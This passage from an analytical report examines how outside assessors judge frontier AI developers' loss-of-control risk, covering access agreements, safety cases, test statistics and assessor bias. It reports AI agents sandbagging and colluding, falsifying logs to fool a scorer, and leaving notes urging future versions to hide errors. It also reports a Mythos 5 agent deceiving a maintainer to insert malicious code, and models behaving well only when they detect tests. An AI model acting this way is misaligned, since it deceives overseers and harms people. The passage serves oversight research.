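Six people is also a small team. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He sells security services, so he has some interest in larger teams, but his view has some support, since three people struggled to read the records of one incident at OpenAI.

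### OpenAI's November agreements

On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced work with four organisations. Two of them, the non-profit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, are new to this subject.

| Assessor | Team and length | What OpenAI opens | What the assessor can publish |
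|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | six people for four months | selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant code and data, monitoring systems, results of training runs | two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential information but not findings it merely dislikes |
| Goodfire | interpretability researchers, working with OpenAI's own | "deep access" to internal models and systems, for monitoring and debugging training runs | lessons and findings as the work goes on, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
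| METR | two planned assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring | for the first, checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | six weeks from early December | a handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning; selected alignment tests; transcripts and safety case documents | a report on released models only, from which OpenAI may redact non-public information |

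These terms give the assessors much more than access to a finished model. Apollo Research can look for the origins of deceptive behaviour in training, and according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. But the assessors still have less access than an employee, since OpenAI describes the opened material as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

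The largest difference is in contact with staff. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may question, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer who believes a manager is hiding a problem is therefore unlikely to approach the assessors.

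Information from approved employees is also hard to use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a rule that Apollo Research may publish information from such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can still report the refusal.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR, the US public radio network, that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. That is a serious omission because staff often mention a problem to one another long before anyone writes a formal report. Some messages are private or irrelevant, but a developer could let assessors search only the channels on safety and incidents.

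METR's part is not fully settled. OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to conduct the two assessments and has "preliminarily agreed" to the second. The work would be less expansive than METR had proposed, according to a footnote found by Mother Jones, but METR would still set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's access in unusual detail. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce will report which ones OpenAI refuses. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If this rule had applied to the July attack, the public might have learned nothing from the assessors about the model behind most of it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's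 board receives the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it.

Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI fired him. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". His recent firing may have biased him, but he knows better than most people what assessors need.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. The word "phase" in the announcement suggests more may follow, and Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the agreements, because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but should also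 say clearly that they do not fulfil Altman's promise.

The lack of standards does little to explain why OpenAI gave narrower access, since Anthropic had given METR far broader access a month earlier without any. OpenAI may have good reasons to begin cautiously, but in that case "employee-like" was the wrong description of the access it gave.

### Protecting secrets without hiding problems

Developers are right to worry about what assessors might learn. A competitor would pay well for the details of a successful training method, and an assessor who knows them would still know them after changing jobs. The security risk may be worse, because someone who stole an evaluator's credentials might copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or remove its safeguards.

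Working on site can reduce this risk because nothing sensitive has to cross the internet. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, records of everything that assessors open, locked rooms, limits on taking notes away and a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. Other industries already use similar measures. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to a bank's systems, and experts in American patent cases read the other side's source code on a secured computer and cannot take copies away. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards for assessors who must work remotely but need to see inside a model.

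Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that assessors also need to keep some of their tests private. A developer that saw the tests could train its model to pass them, perhaps without meaning to, which would make the results worthless. If assessors work on company laptops, the logs that protect the developer could also reveal the tests and the names of employees who spoke to the assessors. A sensible compromise would be for an independent custodian to keep the logs and open them only if a leak is suspected.

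Publication needs a similar compromise. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September, which include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This is standard practice in computer security and makes sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit. But the repair needs a deadline, or a developer could delay publication by never finishing it.

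Apollo Research argues that a trusted third-party assessor can review sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, which supports an honest developer's claims without exposing its secrets. The public then has to trust the assessor, but a regulator should not have to. Officials with suitable security clearance could read the full report and the evidence behind it, even when competitors and the public see a redacted version.

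### Telling real access from nominal access

A regulator could ask ten questions of any developer that says it has given inspectors access. A contract can secure some of the answers, but others depend on the law.

| Question | Real access | Nominal access | What can secure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models can assessors examine? | all that the company is training or using | released models and a few that it selects | contract |
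| Can they test working systems? | they run their own attacks | they read the company's test results | contract |
| Can they read everyday records? | incident logs and relevant internal messages | documents prepared for the visit | contract |
| Whom can they question? | anyone relevant, in private | people on an approved list | contract, but only law can protect staff reliably |
| What can the developer redact? | narrowly defined secrets, and assessors can dispute each redaction | any non-public information | contract |
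| What follows a refused request? | a written reason and an appeal to someone outside the company | the developer's decision is final | law |
| Can assessors arrive without warning? | yes, at any site | only by appointment | law, if the developer objects |
| Who chooses the assessors? | the regulator | the developer | law |
| Does the regulator see the full findings? | yes, without the developer's consent | only if the developer agrees | law |
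| Can the developer end the access? | no | yes | law |

The contractual items are worth securing now, because legislation is slow and assessors have already found faults without it. But a developer with something to hide will refuse to sign such a contract, or will sign one that excludes the relevant team. Only a law can compel that developer to give access and punish it for falsifying records or retaliating against an employee who answers questions.

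Anthropic's arrangement with METR appears to meet most of the contractual tests, although the first report was heavily redacted. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research gives good access to training records but poor access to staff and internal messages. Neither agreement gives a regulator any right to enter, and no known law would require either company to renew its agreement.

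## Judging whether a developer poses the risk

An assessor with good access to a developer's models, staff and records still has to decide what the evidence means. That judgement depends mostly on what the models could do, what they tend to do, whether the safeguards would catch and contain them, and whether the company acts on warnings. It makes sense to assess ability first, because a model that can't hack, deceive or plan ahead is unlikely to escape control, however badly its training went. Establishing that a model lacks these abilities can save much of the later work.

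For a single run of an agent, the answers combine roughly like this:

P(serious harm) = P(it tries) × P(nobody stops it) × P(it succeeds)

Each probability applies only if the event before it has happened. Suppose that a model tries something seriously harmful in 1 run out of 10,000, and that safeguards and staff stop 99% of its attempts. Then one run in a million includes an attempt that isn't stopped, so a company that started 30,000 runs a day would have one about every 33 days. But the 99% has to hold for the attempts that the model would really make. If the model tried only when it noticed that nobody was watching, the true figure could be far lower.

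### What the models could do

Assessors measure a model's ability by how hard a task it can complete. For loss of control, the most relevant tasks are the steps of an escape, such as finding passwords, breaking into other machines and setting up a copy of the model on them. The worst finding would be that a model can complete the whole sequence without help. The agents in the July attack completed several of these steps.

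Even a simple score needs interpretation. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. The model scores low if cheating counts as failure and high if it counts as success. Inspectors assessing the risk of losing control should worry about the cheating either way, because an agent that can get around the rules of a test may also be able to get around a company's rules.

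A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list assumptions an assessor makes when treating a failure as reassuring. The assessor must have thought of all the important dangers, the test tasks must be good substitutes for the real ones, and the model must have performed as well as it can. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think many of these assumptions can't yet be justified well.

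Some evidence supports their view. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many early evaluations treated models like chatbots. A conversation reveals little about what an agent can do with tools over several days. A model may also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 doing this to avoid having its abilities removed. Tests of single agents would also have missed what the July agents could do as a group. A finding that a model can do something dangerous is therefore much more reliable than a finding that it can't.

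### What the models tend to do

Evidence of a model's tendencies comes from tests that tempt it to misbehave, records of its training, and its everyday work inside the company. An assessor should count it against a developer if a model knowingly breaks a limit or hides what it has done, especially during ordinary work. For example, UA.News reported that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave notes for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and rule-breaking from users. One well-documented case like this is enough to show that a tendency exists, but not how common the behaviour is.

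A model's tendencies also vary with its instructions. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compared an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with the released one. The released version schemed half as often when Apollo gave it no particular goal, but the rate did not change significantly when Apollo pressed it to pursue one. A developer could truthfully publish only the first result, so an assessor should ask for the results under every set of instructions the developer tried.

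Tests before release can miss a tendency that takes a long time to appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests hadn't caught, and its persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted. An assessor may therefore learn more from records of real work than from another set of short tests.

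A low rate of misbehaviour may also mean that training has taught the model to behave well when it is being graded. A July 2026 study summarized in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* found that when developers train their commercial models with reinforcement learning, the models become more inclined to do whatever they think the grader rewards. Visible misbehaviour in frontier models has been falling over the same period, and the same training could be the cause.

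An assessor can try to find out whether the tests would have caught a misaligned model. Redwood Research describes two ways to do this. One is to check whether the model is capable of fooling the tests, deliberately or otherwise. The other is to train similar models to misbehave in a particular way and see whether the tests catch them. The post argues that neither method strongly supports today's assessments. Training models to misbehave is still worthwhile, but faults planted this way may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident, because somebody had to think of them first.

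### Whether the safeguards would catch and contain them

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* suggests asking whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm. Assessors need to attack the monitoring themselves, measure how long staff take to respond, and check whether anyone can stop the agents. They should count it against the developer if a serious attack goes unnoticed, if nobody with authority to act receives the alarm, or if the most dangerous work has no monitoring. Outside testers found ways to evade monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

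A monitor that catches every planted attack may still miss real ones. If it caught all of 300 attacks, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, even if the attacks were as varied and skilful as a model's own. Planted attacks probably won't be, because human testers repeat the tricks they know, and a model that has read about monitoring may invent others. The developer may also change the system soon after the test, so METR and Redwood's findings about OpenAI describe its monitoring in July better than its current monitoring.

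An alarm log with few or no alerts can mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitors missed what they did. An assessor can tell the difference only by reading some of the unflagged transcripts. Monitoring also prevents damage only if staff respond in time. If agents can do serious damage in 13 hours and the staff who can stop them take a day to respond, even a perfect alarm won't prevent it.

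### Whether the company acts on warnings

The best evidence is a company's history of alarms, including who saw each one, what they decided and how long they took. The assessor should give a lot of weight to cases where staff recognised a serious warning and carried on, or where the same fault returned after a supposed repair. OpenAI did badly by this measure in the weeks before the July attack. Axios reported that the company conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

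The remedy depends on why the staff failed to respond. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the OpenAI team that noticed agents talking to one another in May didn't understand the significance. That would call for better training or more expert staff. The on-call staff who let the ExploitGym run continue in June had traced an alert to the right place but still saw no need to stop the run, which suggests that the company needed a stricter rule about when to stop.

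Hindsight can make an assessor too harsh. A company may correctly dismiss thousands of false alarms and miss one real one, but an investigator who starts from the disaster sees only the mistake. A company that records every incident may also look worse than one that records none. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and the number is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI counted incidents and how many its rivals had.

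Assessors can reduce both problems by randomly sampling past warnings, including those that came to nothing. They should also give credit for good responses. When OpenAI's long-running model began to fail in new ways, for example, the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

### Safety cases and Apollo Research's four claims

A developer can organise all this evidence in a safety case. The case starts with a conclusion, such as "this model is acceptably safe for use inside the company", and divides it into smaller claims. The developer must give evidence for each claim and explain why the claims together support the conclusion. An assessor can then challenge one claim at a time and see how much of the case would fail if that claim were false.

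*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches three broad arguments a developer could make that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming: the model is too weak to do it, the safeguards would stop it, or the model has no inclination to try. The first is the easiest to test, but it will stop being true as models improve. Developers will then have to rely on the other two, for which the evidence is poorer.

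Apollo Research published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, a framework centred on public assessments of specific claims, on 30 September 2026. Assessors take a precise statement by the developer and look for evidence that it is false. Unlike in a general review, the developer can't answer a bad result by changing what it had promised. The next day, Apollo published four claims that it thinks every safety case about scheming must make. OpenAI's announcement of its November pilot, which Mowshowitz quotes, lists four claims that Apollo will assess. "Subversion" here means working covertly against the developer's intentions. The table gives examples of evidence that would count for or against each claim.

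| Claim about OpenAI's models | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | a search of the exercises and rewards finds none that favoured it, and it does not become more common between checkpoints | an exercise rewarded agents for getting around oversight, and they did it more often as training went on |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) do not elicit subversion | skilled testers find none with methods that reliably catch planted faults | one case that the testers can reproduce |
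| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | a search of complete records finds none, and the search has a known and low failure rate | one confirmed attempt |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | monitors notice it in planted cases, and the model can't do the task without writing its reasoning down | a model carries out a subversive task while its written reasoning looks innocent or makes no sense to readers |

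The claim about detectable reasoning supports two of the other claims. If a model can hide its reasons, testers may mistake subversion for an unintentional error, and a search of internal records may miss it. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo already gives some reason to doubt that reasoning will be detectable. Models in the study sometimes reasoned in strange terms that they used consistently but that readers couldn't understand, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

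The claims about evaluations and internal use are much easier to refute than to verify, because a single good counterexample can refute them. They also need a tighter definition of subversion. In July, agents falsified records of their own actions to fool a scorer. OpenAI could call this ordinary cheating, while an assessor could call it subversion. If they settle the definition only after seeing the evidence, each will be tempted to choose the one that suits them.

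Apollo will receive records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which will be especially useful for assessing the claim about training. If staff noticed deception and trained the model until they no longer saw it, they might have removed the deception or only its visible signs. METR also recommends that assessors look for this.

Even if all four claims are true, OpenAI could still lose control of a model. The claims don't cover whether staff respond to an alarm or whether anyone can switch off a faulty system that never schemed. Apollo's access is also limited to agreed models and periods, so a favourable result wouldn't automatically apply to the next model. A regulator should treat the four claims as one part of a safety case.

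Barnett and Thiergart would be stricter about gaps in the argument. They want regulators to halt development if the evaluations show unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify the assumptions behind them. Since they think many of those assumptions are impossible to justify well today, their rule could stop much of frontier development now. A government that doesn't want that could still make developers declare their assumptions, which takes little effort and shows assessors what to check.

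### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR has made the broadest outside judgement of this kind so far. Its Frontier Risk Report, dated 19 May 2026, covers internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be for the company to remove it.

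METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It ran its own tests on the companies' internal models and on public ones. It also used what the companies told it, the results of the earlier attack on Anthropic's monitoring, and published research. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. It assessed the companies instead of individual releases, so it could cover models that no customer had seen.

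METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), David Rein, the METR employee who had tested Anthropic's monitoring, found the models too poor at some essential steps to do meaningful damage yet. METR expected agents to be able to start substantially more robust rogue deployments in the following months.

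The July attack fits this judgement fairly well. Agents at OpenAI organised themselves without permission and ran a campaign for days, but OpenAI could still end it by stopping the runs. One incident can't confirm a judgement about four companies, but METR was looking for this kind of danger two months before most people had heard of it.

METR's report has several limits. A regulator can't tell whether "plausibly" means a 5% or a 50% chance. Any company could withdraw without the public knowing until it approved its own information for publication. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public facts, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

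METR stands by its conclusions and is open about all of this. But a regulator needs to know which company has the worst safeguards, and the public report was written to avoid identifying it. The sample is also unreliable because companies could leave silently. If the worst company had left, the remaining ones would have made the industry look safer than it was.

### What 122 test runs can show

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its own laboratory. In late July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that agents try to break into. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of those runs.

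In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. According to Scientific American, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

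The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time.

The 19 actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8.2%. If the runs were independent and representative, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 4.5% to 14%. But the rate differed greatly between models. All 19 actions came from two models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

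| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to about 7% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

No model in the table had the average rate of 8%, and AISI would have got a different average just by running Mythos 5 more or less often. An assessor should therefore report each model's rate separately, even though this makes the intervals wider.

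A perfect result would also have proved less than people might expect. If r is the true rate per run, the chance of seeing nothing in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that n clean runs can't rule out at the usual level of confidence:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 122 clean runs, the event rate r could be as high as 2.4%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an assessor would need about 30,000 runs with no event. Even a rate near that limit would be a concern for a large developer, since OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at the time of the July attack. If 30,000 agents each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an unsanctioned action, the chance of at least one such action would be about 95%.

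These calculations assume that the runs are independent, and AISI's weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them. Statisticians can allow for this kind of clustering by calculating an effective number of runs:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in a group and ρ measures how similar the runs within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). To use invented values, if AISI's 122 runs came in groups of ten with ρ = 0.5, they would give about as much information as 22 independent runs. A clean result would then be consistent with a rate of up to 13%.

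The runs weren't representative of ordinary use either. The task was hard, the filters were off, and in some runs AISI's instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. It also says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The 8% is therefore a poor guide to how customers' agents behave, but more relevant to developers that run hacking tests under similar conditions.

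None of the 19 actions was a catastrophe, and nobody can calculate the rate of catastrophes from the rate of small offences. An assessor can at most use the small offences to estimate how often models try, and then judge separately what would happen if a more capable model tried.

### When a model knows it is being tested

Test runs may not show how a model usually behaves if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only during tests can pass any number of them.

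OpenAI and Apollo Research came across this problem in an experiment that OpenAI published as *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to think about written rules against deception before acting. They then counted "covert actions", such as lying, secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly, across more than 180 test environments. The Decoder reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

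But the training also made the models mention more openly that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the apparent thirtyfold improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, which wouldn't help in real use, where the model has no reason to suspect a test.

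If a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 of 30,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Its true rate of misbehaviour in those cases could then be 1% instead of 0.01%. The share of tests that a model recognises is as important as the number of tests, but it is hard to measure. Late in its training, o3 mentioned tests at a rate of more than 20%, but that is only a minimum for how often it recognised them, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

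The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks everything in a test is fictional may do things it would refuse to do to a real person. AISI doesn't know to what extent the Mythos 5 agent realised that its targets were real, according to a passage from AISI's technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. If the agent took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, the result may overstate its willingness to deceive people it knows are real. The maintainer was real, though, and a model that mistakes reality for a test can still hurt people.

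Access to a model's internals could help. A model computes a huge number of intermediate values as it works, and researchers can sometimes find a pattern among them that corresponds to the idea of being in a test. They can then look for that pattern in runs where the model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test. They can also weaken the pattern, a technique known as steering, and see whether the model behaves worse. Testers used steering on Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Apollo Research thinks external evaluators need this kind of access, and warns that without it governments may soon find it difficult to verify strong claims about loss of control.

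Steering is only a partial answer, because changing a model's internal values can alter its behaviour in other ways, and researchers may weaken one sign of awareness while missing another. If the model starts misbehaving after steering, the assessor has good reason to distrust its earlier results, but the assessor learns less if it continues to behave well. Internal records are a useful second source because they come from real work, although an agent that has been through thousands of tests may suspect that its real work is another test.

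### Writing the verdict

An assessor shouldn't certify that a developer is safe. In an older article, AISI wrote that the science was too young for independent evaluations to serve as certification, though they could give a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses. Evaluation awareness hasn't made certification easier since then. A useful verdict includes what the assessor found, how confident they are, and what nobody examined.

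The last item deserves as much space as the others, because readers tend to assume that an assessor who mentions no problem in an area has checked it. A standard form also makes developers easier to compare. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets out general principles for reporting results partly for this reason.

Assessors should report their findings separately from any advice on what to do about them. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy the early version of Opus 4, and later wrote that it was still unsure whether the advice had been adequate or overly cautious. That uncertainty did not make its measurements of the model less useful. A regulator may also accept an assessor's findings but disagree about how much risk the public should bear.

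Confidence should have a fixed meaning. "High" could mean that different kinds of evidence agree and that the assessor collected some of them independently, and "low" that the finding depends on a single test or on the developer's word. The form should also allow "could not determine", and the law should say what happens then. As an example, this is how an assessor might fill in the form for OpenAI's internal agents in July 2026, using only what is now public:

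| Question | Finding | Confidence | Not examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could the models do? | They could break into a well-defended company as a group and gain administrator-level access. | high | abilities other than hacking; what they could have done with a more harmful goal |
| What did they tend to do? | Given an impossible task and a way to communicate, hundreds broke rules that many of them recognised. | high for these conditions, low for ordinary work | how often agents broke rules in ordinary internal use; about 10% of the agents' activity |
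| Would the safeguards have caught and contained them? | No. The agents escaped more than once, and no alarm led anyone to stop the attack. | high | whether later repairs work |
| Did the company act on warnings? | Not in time. Staff saw warning signs in May and June and let the tests continue. | medium, because the details come mostly from OpenAI | how staff handled a random sample of other warnings |
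| Did the developer pose the risk? | Yes, of a contained loss of control. Whether it posed a risk of an irreversible one: could not determine. | high for the first, none for the second | models and safeguards introduced since July |

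## Keeping the judgement impartial

Two honest assessors could fill in that form differently. Both would report that the agents broke into Hugging Face, but one might be sure that OpenAI had come close to disaster while the other might write "could not determine". A regulator would want to know whether the difference came from the evidence or from the assessors.

Four things could bias an assessor's verdict: their need for money and access, a background shared with the people they examine, their existing beliefs about AI, and the aims of the government that wants the verdict. Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these has biased a verdict on a frontier model. Most of the evidence comes from assessors' descriptions of their own position and from other industries.

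### Money and access

An assessor who offends a developer may lose the chance to examine it again. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on registering AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, CalMatters reports.

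METR would benefit from a law that guaranteed it access, so it has some reason to mention the problem. But the admission also makes its reports look less reliable, which is a reason to believe what it admits. Neither statement shows that the pressure has changed a finding. METR reported serious flaws in Anthropic's monitoring in the spring, and Anthropic still gave it much more access in October. However, outsiders would have trouble noticing if an assessor had softened a finding.

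A charity that accepts no fee is still under this pressure, because it can't work without models to test. Small organisations are especially exposed to it. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15% of the auditor's fees. About five developers would count as very large under the FRONTIER Act, so an auditor that worked only for those five, and equally for each, would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that Apollo Research had 15 to 20 employees, and the six people it is sending to OpenAI would be at least 30% of a staff that size.

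A developer can also try to buy its assessor. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand the security breaches. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of that report, adds that the price discussed was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion. The companies reached no deal, and Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. In November OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its four assessors.

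Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, so Goodfire is examining OpenAI while partly owned by an OpenAI rival. OpenAI has also considered buying Goodfire. Nothing suggests that these ties have affected Goodfire's work. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and that seems right, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for the results. Contract work on safety is useful, but a regulator shouldn't count it as an independent judgement.

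Pressure on a developer's staff can bias a verdict too. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues "are afraid to speak". If they are, assessors will hear about fewer problems and unintentionally reach more lenient verdicts.

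### A small field

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and many of them know the people they evaluate. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before she founded METR in 2022, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Balesni worked at Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, which Apollo is now assessing. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

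Government draws on the same people. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on California's November report, is a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

Having worked for a developer doesn't always make an assessor lenient. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective from outside. Former employees also know where to look for problems. Shared blind spots are probably a bigger danger than favouritism. If a developer and its assessor learned the same ideas about how a dangerous model behaves, neither will test for anything else.

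The company's control of the evidence makes this worse. A commentary in War on the Rocks calls it a form of "epistemic" capture when public authorities have to rely on companies for know-how, models and incident data. It points out that in the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI defined the period under review and supplied the datasets behind much of the analysis. Even a fully independent-minded investigator can still see the incident mostly as the company first framed it.

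Embedding assessors in a company increases the risk that they will lose their impartiality. Some psychologists think auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A METR employee who works in Anthropic's offices for months, beside people with similar training and worries, may come to see its problems as Anthropic does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant, partly for this reason. An AI regulator should do the same, though an assessor may need months to learn how a developer's systems work and would have to start again at the next developer.

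### Earlier beliefs

Most tests for loss of control leave a lot of room for interpretation. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the conditions of the test. An assessor has to judge what the results show beyond those conditions, and that judgement depends on what they already believed.

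Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose two assessors see a result with a ratio of 5. An assessor who had put the chance that a model would try to escape at 1% should raise it to about 5%, and one who had put it at 50% should raise it to about 83%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but a regulator who hears from only one of them might do nothing or stop the model, depending on which one it hears from.

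More evidence would eventually bring the two estimates together. After three independent results of the same strength, they would be about 56% and 99%. Aviation has had enough crashes for engineers to check their predictions against them, but nobody can do this for an irreversible loss of control. Published estimates of that risk range from a few per cent to near certainty.

The bias can go in either direction. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. The criticism has some force, because people who fear AI are more likely to become evaluators, and a charity whose donors share that fear may raise money more easily when it finds danger. But people who think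 the risk is manageable are more likely to join a developer or invest in one. A regulator that excluded everyone with a prior opinion would have almost nobody left who understood the subject.

Two interpretations of the July incident differ in this way, though both fit the transcripts. OpenAI describes much of the agents' deception as reward hacking. The War on the Rocks commentary accepts that technical explanation but finds it more troubling than malice, because agents merely pursuing a good score might deceive people or sacrifice themselves for the group.

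### The state's own interests

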